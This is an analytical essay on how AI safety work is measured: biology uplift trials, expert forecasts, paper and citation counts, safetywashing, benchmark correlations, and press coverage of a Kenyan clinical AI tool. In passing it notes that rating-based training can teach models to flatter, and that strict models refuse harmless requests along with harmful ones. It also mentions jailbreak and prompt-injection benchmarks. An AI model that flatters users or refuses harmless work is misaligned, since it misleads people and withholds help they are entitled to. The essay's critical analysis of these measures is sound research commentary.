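Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people without AI, AI without people, and the two together. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. A model of harm also needs the difference between these performances. A rise in the success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% is a tenfold uplift but adds nine successes per 100,000 attempts, while a rise from 10% to 20% is a twofold uplift and adds 10,000.

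*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of LLM assistance in biology. The researchers randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that together stand in for the work of making a virus.

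Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for this comparison to show much. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without it. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

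By the sample-size formula for controlled experiments, a trial would need about 320 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%, but only about 30 to detect a fivefold rise. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift that should cause concern. So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large uplift over eight weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

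To use the result in a risk model, an analyst has to assume that the ratio for the stand-in tasks also holds for the real harm, and then guess p₀. If p₀ were 0.1%, a ratio of 1.4 would add 0.04 percentage points and a ratio of 2.62 would add 0.16. Both are inside the range of the invented example, so the trial could narrow that range if somebody knew p₀. The 6.6% can't be used as p₀ because it is the chance of finishing an exercise in a fully stocked laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that a safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks, but nobody can ethically check it against the dangerous task itself. They also find that the companies' own uplift studies have too few participants, lack control groups and differ too much to compare.

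Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' 16%. This is a bad sign for the safety case, which relies on expert judgement for most of the links that tests can't support.

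The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

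Parry and colleagues then asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. Removing all of that uplift would prevent one outbreak every 250 years, or an average of 400 deaths a year if each outbreak killed 100,000 people. The risk rose much less than the uplift, partly because the question also covered laboratory accidents, which can happen without a novice using a chatbot. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if models reach several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By the same arithmetic, the extra risk is 1,200 deaths a year.

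### How many deaths did Covid vaccines prevent?

Vaccine researchers have far better data than researchers who model catastrophic AI harm. Governments count deaths and doses, and randomised trials measured how well the COVID-19 vaccines work. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries in the year to 8 December 2021. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

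*Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, by Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, estimates that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024. About 1.1 million of those were averted before the Omicron variant, which is nearly the same period as Watson's, so the two estimates for that period differ by a factor of about 13. A third estimate, from the USC Schaeffer Center, is 2.4 million for 141 countries from January to August 2021.

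Watson and colleagues simulated each country's epidemic with and without vaccines. They kept the underlying spread of the virus the same in both versions because they could not predict how governments and people would have reacted to many more deaths. People would probably have stayed at home more, so this choice probably raises the estimate of deaths prevented. Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied four numbers for each age group: its size, the share who would have caught the virus without vaccines, the share of those who would have died, and the vaccines' effectiveness. They assumed that 20% of people would have caught it before Omicron, and also tried values from 10% to 40%.

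Ioannidis and colleagues attribute the gap to the high fatality rates and high vaccine effectiveness assumed in Watson's model, and to the unreliability of such models. Disagreement about whether vaccines slowed transmission can't explain most of the gap, because 15.5 million of the 19.8 million prevented deaths in Watson's higher estimate were among people whom the vaccine protected directly.

Readers would hardly expect a gap this large from the published ranges. Watson's two 95% ranges, 13.7 to 15.9 million and 19.1 to 20.4 million, don't overlap even though both come from one model. They cover uncertainty about the spread of the virus and the vaccines' effectiveness, but not the choice of death count or counterfactual. Ioannidis and colleagues got 1.4 to 4.0 million by changing one input at a time and 1.0 to 6.0 million by changing two, and they say the full uncertainty is wider still.

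Each of these estimates is at least a million lives saved for the period it covers, so the vaccines were worth having whichever estimate is right. A model of catastrophic misuse can't support a similar conclusion about a safety measure, because its low estimate may be one event in 2,000 years.

### Pricing safety work in catastrophes averted

Some people who do or fund AI safety research have tried to value a whole career in this way. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The post uses three simple models to estimate what one more person in the field achieves, with results of 10, 49 and an average of 286 microdooms.

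The results follow almost directly from the assumptions, and none of the models contains a measurement of what any safety work has done. The 286 comes from assuming that the 350 people then in the field were together cutting the risk by ten percentage points, and dividing that by 350. The 10 comes from assuming that growth to 10,000 people would cut the risk by ten points, and dividing that by the 9,650 newcomers. The 49 comes from assuming that 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, with each newcomer adding less than the one before. The curve that gives 49 also implies that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about ten points.

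The post calls its models "extremely naive" but converts a microdoom into 8,000 present-day lives. It values those lives at 40 million dollars, because a top charity needs about 5,000 dollars to save one. Commenters objected that most research has little influence, and that somebody else might have done the same work a little later. One cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued against taking expected-value estimates literally. The commenter added that health charities find out much sooner whether their estimates were right. Safety research could also do harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development, but none of the three models allows for a negative result.

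Two people who disagree about how many humans will ever live can still compare projects in microdooms. But their counts may differ greatly if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer than the other does.

Analysts can avoid guessing about catastrophe by counting quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year of full-time research, which they weight by the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and how soon the work happens. This lets them compare a workshop with a student course by cost per weighted year. The weights are still judgements. If research loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, a research year now is worth six in eight years' time. If it gains a fifth with each year of delay, because later researchers will have better models to study, a research year now is worth less than a quarter of one in eight years' time. The choice between these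 assumptions can be enough to determine whether analysts favour funding students or established researchers. Weighted years also measure research activity, which is several steps away from any harm prevented.

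## Counts of papers and citations

Anyone who finds weighted research years too speculative can instead count papers and how often other papers cite them. Both numbers are easy to get from a database. Most universities consider citations when deciding whom to promote, and journalists have used paper counts to ask whether the AI industry takes safety as seriously as it says. But writing a paper is just the first step toward preventing harm, so a count is a useful proxy only if the later steps usually follow.

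### How many safety papers there are

The best-known figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. These averages depend on the date of the count, because papers gain citations as they age. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023.

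ETO's definition of AI safety research covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. To find these articles, staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels. ETO calls the definition broad by design and says that readers should treat the totals as estimates. The definition includes work on explainable AI, biased training data and systems that fail on noisy inputs, but excludes most work on privacy. Someone mainly worried that a chatbot will help to make a weapon would probably find only a small part of the 30,000 articles relevant.

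Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* brought the 2% figure to a wider audience in 2024, and added that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. Other counts were done differently. A 2026 tally covered every paper accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model used the titles and abstracts to put work on fairness, explainability and factual reliability in separate categories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total for papers on language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

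| Count | What it covers | Safety papers | Share of all papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 | 2% |
| Conference tally | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
| Chu and colleagues | Language-model papers, late 2022 to late 2024 | Nearly 50,000 | About 20% |

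Safety research makes up from 2% to 20% of the field, depending on how people define both. A campaigner who thinks companies neglect safety can quote the lowest figure and a company can quote the highest, though both figures are real counts.

Rankings of organisations depend just as much on how papers are counted. If the conference tally counts each paper only for the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If it counts a paper for every organisation with at least one author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit among authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

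### Four conditions

A paper prevents harm only if its findings are right, somebody builds them into a deployed control, the control works in real use, and the harm it stops would otherwise have happened. The number of papers is a good proxy for harm prevented if a fairly steady share of them meets all four conditions.

Suppose that researchers publish 1,000 safety papers and 60% are right. Companies build controls from 5% of those, half of the controls work in real use, and half of the working ones stop a harm that nothing else would have stopped. Then seven or eight of the 1,000 papers have prevented harm. If the shares are instead 40%, 2%, 30% and 30%, the number falls below one. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if the real shares drifted from the first set to the second, fewer papers would prevent harm even if the total number of papers doubled. The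 papers that do prevent harm won't matter equally either, since one method might protect millions of users and another a few hundred.

### Whether the findings are right

Citation counts can be a poor sign of quality in the social sciences. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared the citations of 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments three projects had repeated. The papers whose results failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the others, or about 16 more a year. That is a big gap, since a typical paper in the economics journals collected six to ten citations a year.

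Papers whose results failed to replicate were still cited more than the others after the projects published the failures. Only 12% of the later citations that the researchers checked mentioned that the result had failed to replicate. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which results would fail, so people who looked could see the weaknesses. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they can't establish the cause from their data.

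These were experiments on people, and the gap may be smaller in AI, where researchers often publish their code and anyone can rerun it. Chu and colleagues tested this on 31 safety benchmarks, covering jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads) and hallucination. Two researchers tried to run the code for each benchmark, with a limit of four hours. The code for 12 benchmarks ran as published, and nine more ran after repairs. Three would not run, and seven had no code. Chu and colleagues report that 61% of the benchmarks require modifications, but that figure includes the ten that never ran, and only 29% ran after repairs.

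Repairs matter because two teams may fix the same benchmark in different ways and then publish scores that are not comparable. The published material can also be hazardous. The files for JailbreakBench, a much-cited benchmark, include 1,803 harmful answers that researchers extracted from models, with no warning attached. If any of these answers helped somebody do damage, that damage would count against the benchmark under C in the harm formula.

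Chu and colleagues then compared each benchmark's citations per day with its other characteristics. The strongest correlation was with the fame of its best-known author, measured by the h-index, which is 30 for someone with 30 papers that each have at least 30 citations. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the benchmarks in the same order. Papers with code that ran also had more citations than papers with no accessible code. Citations had no significant link with how well the code was written or maintained, though a moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample of 27 sets of files. Famous authors may also do better work, so these results don't prove that researchers choose what to cite by its author's fame. They do suggest that citations indicate something about whether a benchmark is usable and rather little about whether it is well made.

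### Whether anyone uses them, and whether they work

Most of the papers Strauss and colleagues collected concern models before release, especially training and testing. Only four papers in the dataset deal with moderation and filtering as companies practise it. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' cover high-risk uses or failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucination. Nine of the companies' papers cover medical settings and eight cover misinformation.

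These shares are probably a little low, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords. A paper on a diagnostic chatbot would count as medical only if it mentioned something like hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The conference tally also includes 199 papers on safeguards, but published work on how safeguards perform once the public is using them seems to be rare.

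Strauss and colleagues blame access and incentives. The companies hold the logs that would show what happens in use, and publishing them could give evidence to people who sue. A control may therefore work well without producing a paper. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping research to itself for competitive reasons. If so, its safety work may have held steady or grown even as it published less. Anthropic published auto mode's miss rate in company posts, which counts of academic papers would probably leave out.

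A method can also be popular and useless. Some people who advise safety researchers call this hidden failure. They describe impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, and point out that only adoption is easy to see. A team with users, citations and funding will seem successful to itself and its friends, even if its tool makes no difference or makes things worse. An ordinary business has some protection against this because customers stop paying for a product that doesn't work, but buyers of safety controls can seldom tell whether they work. In the RealHarm test, one moderation product flagged well-behaved chatbots nearly as often as badly behaved ones. A firm could install, recommend and cite that product without noticing the problem.

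### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many safety papers report progress as a higher score on a safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that progress would have happened without safety research. They gave a set of chat models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

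About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well a model's answers match what people prefer, correlated with capability at 79% and 62%. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 67%, so on this evidence MT-Bench is another capability test. Measures of bias and of calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had low correlations with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

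A developer can therefore raise many safety scores by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting such gains as safety research. They attribute it partly to public relations and to researchers trying to please grantmakers. They also think people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety work.

A bigger model that makes fewer false statements does prevent harm, but the improvement would have arrived with the next model anyway. A safety paper that reports it therefore fails the fourth condition and doesn't deserve credit for it. Ren and colleagues add that a more capable model is also more useful to someone who means harm, so total risk can rise while truthfulness improves.

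The later *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined AI agents are to use harmful tools, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, so it has served as a measure of safety in one paper and of capability in another.

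In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. BBQ accuracy looks like an important exception to Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that bias tests were mostly independent of capability.

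A single safety score may not make much sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness was almost unrelated to the ability that TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, helps to measure.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests for agents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was among the worst at resisting planted instructions, and when judging records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm may make a weak model look safer than it is, because an agent that tries a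 harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a clear trade-off between two of the tests with seven models (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A paper that had stopped at seven would have reported the trade-off, and other papers could have cited it for years.

The "about half" figure in *Safetywashing* is therefore a less complete guide than it was in 2024. Some newer benchmarks do measure something other than capability, but a gain on one of them may not carry over to another benchmark labelled "safety". Wang and colleagues also say that the outside measures they compared the tests with are stand-ins for real-world harm, so we learn little about how many people get hurt even where the tests and those measures agree.

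### More papers, faster

The number of papers can rise simply because papers have become easier to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post their work before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in the first eight years and again in the next two. Boboris gives AI tools as one of the reasons.

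The news site The Insider reported that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years. If safety had kept a constant share of that category, the number of safety papers would also have grown more than sixfold, even if researchers' priorities had not changed. Volunteer moderators have been seeing thin papers on narrow topics and single studies split into several papers. Splitting a study into three papers triples its contribution to a paper count, and can also raise the citation count because the three papers can cite one another.

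Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month as a stopgap, and rejected papers count toward the limit. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so five colleagues who take turns could still post ten papers a month. Anyone measuring a trend in arXiv paper counts across this autumn will have to account for the new limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. Avasthi argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let a researcher get from a question to a result in days, and that the work is no less real for being fast. Some of the growth in papers surely does reflect real work. But a paper count can't distinguish a researcher who answers three questions from one who splits the answer to one question across three papers, and telling them apart by hand takes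 expert time that arXiv says it lacks.

Using shares instead of totals corrects for the overall growth in papers. In the conference tally, safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so safety papers increased much faster than the field as a whole. Relabelling can still inflate a share. The language model behind the tally was given only titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to present their work, and Ren and colleagues describe grant applicants with a reason to choose the word "safety". In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the tally's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had such a link. Some of the newcomers are probably bringing new ideas to safety, while others are probably describing their existing work in new terms.

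### Following one technique

Training on human feedback is a good technique to follow from paper to product because safety researchers helped develop it and most chatbots now depend on it. In a well-known 2017 paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and asked which clip was better. A model learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the software that controlled the robots and played the games. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the company's language model GPT-3 by having people rank its answers.

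The paper by Ouyang and colleagues has about 13,000 citations, but it is missing from the data that Strauss and colleagues used, as they point out. OpenAI's generative AI papers have 17,709 citations in that data, and including this paper would raise the total by nearly three-quarters.

People adopted the technique. In January 2022, OpenAI made the resulting models the default for customers who used its models through their own software, and it released ChatGPT that November. The technique's effects have also been measured. On tasks that gave the model a text to work from, the new models made up information not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect, but did not improve on tests of bias.

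The fall from 41% to 21% is a process measure. Estimating any harm it prevented would require knowing what customers did with the answers, but Ouyang and colleagues were testing a model and didn't follow its users. The evaluation of AI Consult in Kenya went further, using physicians' grades and phone calls with patients, and even then the effect on patients remained uncertain.

It is also unclear what would have happened without safety researchers. Human feedback makes a model more pleasant and useful as well as less toxic, so companies might well have developed the technique a little later for commercial reasons. A more useful chatbot also attracts more users. In the harm formula, p falls because a smaller share of answers is bad, but N rises, so total harm can go up or down. Training on ratings can also teach models to flatter. Some critics argue that early safety work helped start the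 race between AI companies. None of this makes the technique a mistake, but we can't tell from its 13,000 citations whether it reduced harm a lot, reduced it a little or increased it.

### What the counts are good for

A count is useful because it takes little work, and anyone using the same definition can repeat it and get the same answer. An estimate of harm prevented usually depends on a guess about h, and two honest analysts may guess very differently.

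Paper counts are also a reasonable way to see where research effort goes. Strauss and colleagues identified the lack of research on deployed systems by counting papers. The conference tally included 657 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, but nine on AI control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do) and three on biological risk. Such counts can help a funder look for neglected topics, although a topic may have few papers because it is hard to publish on or because the work is secret.

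Comparisons between countries need more care. According to ETO's current tables, India's output of safety articles grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, and these articles average 13 citations, against 48 for American ones. Part of that gap must exist because so many of the Indian articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

A more serious defence is that research often brings benefits much later that nobody could have measured at the time. David Crotty, an academic publisher, makes this case in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing. In the early 1950s, Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani studied how bacteria resist viruses. An assessor in 1955 would have found no benefit to patients in their work. In the 1960s other scientists traced the resistance to enzymes that cut up viral DNA, and in the 1970s they learned to use those enzymes as tools, which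 led to genetic engineering and synthetic human insulin.

This is a good reason not to demand a figure for harm prevented from every paper. It is a weaker reason to trust counts, because a count in 1955 would have treated their paper the same as one that led nowhere. The timescale may also differ. Human feedback went from a well-known paper to a commercial product in about five years, which is slow for the AI industry but much faster than insulin.

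Crotty also objects to scoring researchers on "societal impact", which many funders now ask for. Impact takes different forms in different fields and may take decades to appear. Even the obvious indicators are easy to distort. If funders reward patents, researchers will patent whatever they can, and the patents may then block other people's work. Estimates of harm prevented would also be distorted if money depended on them, since a company could choose generous values for r and h without saying anything provably false. This is another case of Goodhart's law, so a better measure will need some protection against manipulation by the people it rewards.

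Crotty does value citations as a record of where ideas came from. We know that insulin production goes back to Luria and Bertani because each group of scientists cited the one before. Someone could do the same for AI, starting from a control whose effect a trial has measured and following the citations back to the papers that made it possible. With enough such controls, a funder could see which kinds of research had tended to lead to effective ones, but at present there would be very few to start from.

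## Press coverage

Citations record which researchers used an idea, so organisations that want to show influence outside research often count news coverage instead. A media-monitoring service can supply the figures within minutes. Unlike citations, news can reach the people who run AI systems and the people who suffer from those systems' mistakes, so it could plausibly help prevent harm.

### What press figures measure

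The simplest measure of press coverage is the number of articles. Reach, or impressions, adds up the audiences of the outlets that ran them, so it includes people who scrolled past the headline. Advertising value equivalent (AVE) is what the same space would have cost as an advertisement. According to Wadds' *Leadership means confronting the systemic measurement crisis in public relations*, agencies often multiply AVE by an arbitrary factor, on the theory that news coverage is worth more than paid space.

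At least four public radio stations carry on their websites NPR's July 2026 story about AI Consult, the tool that checks clinical officers' notes in Nairobi. A monitoring service could therefore count one reporter's article four times. If an advertisement on each site cost 500 dollars and the agency multiplied the total by three (both figures are invented), the AVE would be 6,000 dollars, even if NPR had reported that the tool harmed patients.

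The public-relations trade has formally rejected AVE since 2010, when 200 delegates from 33 countries adopted the Barcelona Principles, as Adweek's *Weber Shandwick Says Ad Value Equivalency Not Part of PR Measurement* reported. AMEC, the trade's measurement association, maintains the principles, and its *4.0 Barcelona Principles Update* (2025) compares the old and new wordings. The 2010 version read "AVEs are not the value of PR". Version 4.0, the newest, calls AVEs invalid and says practitioners should not use them.

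The Conference Board's *RIP Ad Value Equivalency* (2019) gives two of the reasons against using AVE. Most public-relations programmes don't have the same goals as advertising, and very few of the people who see a story do what the programme wanted. A client who rewards AVE will also get more column inches whether or not they serve any purpose, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Wadds adds that leading monitoring tools still offer AVE because clients keep asking for it, even though many of the tools' makers belong to AMEC.

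AMEC now wants practitioners to report outputs, outcomes and impact. PR Academy's *Launch of Barcelona Principles 4.0 for measurement and evaluation* describes outputs as the content a campaign generates, outcomes as audience engagement, and impact as effects such as changes in behaviour. For an AI safety team, even a change in behaviour is a process measure, because someone who stops trusting a chatbot after reading an article has avoided harm only if the chatbot would have misled them.

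### How reporters covered AI Consult

Reporters covered AI Consult in 2025, when a study found fewer errors in officers' notes, and again in 2026, when a trial found no significant change in what happened to patients.

OpenAI announced the first study on 22 July 2025 and put the reduction in errors in the line below its headline. Much further down, it reported that patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt better, and that a trial of patient outcomes was under way. Park (2025), in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, covered the study for TIME the same day and left out both points. Park quoted two outside experts who welcomed the study, Isaac Kohane of Harvard and Ethan Goh of Stanford. OpenAI thanks both at the end of its post for reviewing the work. Their involvement doesn't make them wrong, but TIME's readers would have assumed they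 had no connection to the study.

Two Kenyan outlets followed in August. Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, and Marita (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics*, wrote nearly identical headlines and quoted the same chief executive, Girish Mohata of the software company Easy Clinic. Both credited Easy Clinic with developing the tool, which OpenAI says Penda built. Both also said that Nature Medicine had published the study, but it was a preprint, as UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes. Nature Medicine did not publish the later trial until June 2026. The two reporters probably worked from the same release, so counting both articles would mostly measure how widely that release spread.

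Mohata's figures also differed from the reported results. Muriuki quotes him on "75% clinician adoption" with no additional workload. The 75% looks like a garbled survey result, since OpenAI reported that 75% of the officers who responded said the tool had substantially improved the care they gave. Visits with the tool were also about three minutes longer, despite the claim of no additional workload.

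The exception is *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, by Sofi, a doctoral researcher in AI and health care. Sofi reported the longer visits and the lack of a significant difference for patients, and warned that reducing process errors doesn't always make patients healthier.

Reporting on the 2026 trial was more careful, perhaps because the organisations behind it were more careful too. The University of Birmingham announced better clinical decisions in the headline of its press release and stated directly underneath that there was no significant difference for patients. Specialist outlets mostly reported both results too. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) has a positive headline but states that patient outcomes "didn't budge". ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general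 practice* (2026) also leads with the gain and gives the patient result in the text. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) has a neutral headline and gives both the raw failure counts, which were slightly higher with the tool, and the adjusted odds ratio, which favours it. NPR asked in its headline whether patients benefited and answered that the study found no evidence that they did. But it also reported a "23% decrease" in treatment failures without saying that this was an adjusted estimate.

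Three of these four news stories on the 2025 study left out the patient result, while all four on the 2026 trial included it. There was surely other coverage of both, and eight stories are too few to support a general rule about health reporting. But they show that counting articles, which gives four for each study, would miss the important difference.

Later stories did little to correct the earlier ones. epocrates, ReachMD and NPR don't mention the 2025 study. TIME corrected its article the day after publication because it had confused 20,000 visits with 20,000 clinicians, but in late July 2026 the article still had no note about the trial. The trial revealed no obvious error in the article, since the 16% figure stands and the trial also found better diagnoses in the notes. But someone who finds the article today will probably assume that preventing medical errors made patients better off.

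Two articles did discuss the studies together. In March, Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, wrote in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* that two studies of the tool had produced different results, and warned against celebrating too early. In October, EconoTimes published a short story, *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). It came 15 months after TIME's article, and few of TIME's readers are likely to have seen it.

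### Which stories get written

The press covers what is new, dramatic or connected with a famous company, and the AI Consult stories show all three. Park presented the study as one of the first real-world tests of its kind. CIO Africa's *Easy Clinic's AI Tool Cuts Diagnostic Errors, Featured By OpenAI* treated OpenAI's attention as news in itself. NPR opened with the four-month-old boy whose heart defect an officer found after an alert.

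That boy's case is unusual because he has a diagnosis and a clinician who says she would have missed it. Most prevented harm gives reporters nothing to describe. An officer changes a prescription after an alert, and the patient recovers, as most patients would have anyway. The invented chatbot's checker saves 600 customers 40 dollars each, but none of them knows it, so none will call a newspaper. A customer who lost 24,000 dollars because the checker failed probably would call one.

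Ranking controls by press coverage is likely to favor those whose rare successes and failures are dramatic. A funder who followed that ranking would tend to neglect controls that prevent small, frequent losses.

### Exaggeration in press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) traced exaggeration in health news, which scientists often blame on journalists, back to university press releases. The study compared 462 releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and the 668 resulting news stories. It counted a release as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

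| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News that contained it, if the release did | News that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If each release led to about the same number of stories, roughly a third of the news contained exaggerated advice (0.40 × 58% + 0.60 × 17% = 33%). If the releases were the cause, accurate releases would have cut that share to 17%. The study can't establish the cause, because press officers and journalists may both be more likely to exaggerate on some topics. But it does show that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases.

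Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. This is encouraging for safety teams that want attention, since it suggests they would lose little coverage by writing an honest release. Journalists may choose stories by topic and then repeat the claims as strongly as the release states them.

No comparable count seems to exist for AI research. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) comes closest, but it discusses the origins of AI hype without measuring how often press releases claim more than the papers do. It argues that researchers share the blame, because both developers and critics describe AI systems in magical or superhuman terms. For example, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind likened the company's game-playing program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien.

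Software could make such a count less work. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model on a small number of labelled examples to detect when a press release exaggerates a paper. Its test set draws on labelled data from Sumner and colleagues and from *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), a replication using releases from 2014 and 2015. The method would need some adjustment for AI, because health releases usually have a peer-reviewed paper to compare against, while an AI company may announce a result in a blog post that serves as both paper and release. It would probably also miss omissions like the one in the AI Consult stories, where Park's figures were accurate.

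### When coverage becomes the measure of harm

Press attention is an even worse proxy for harm when it is part of the harm measure. *RealHarm*, a collection of published chatbot failures, grades each incident by its effect on the organisation that ran the chatbot. Le Jeune and colleagues give negative coverage in major international media as an example of high severity, and coverage in local or specialist media as an example of medium severity. They grade incidents with no immediate effect on the business or its reputation as low severity.

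That is reasonable for their purpose, because bad publicity does harm a company's reputation. They also acknowledge that relying on public reports probably influenced their finding that most of the harm was to reputation. The reasoning becomes circular when somebody uses the grades to judge whether AI is doing less harm to users. Suppose ten chatbots a year misstate a refund policy, each costs its customers the same amount, and by the second year editors are bored with chatbot mistakes. The weights are those of the medical benchmark NOHARM.

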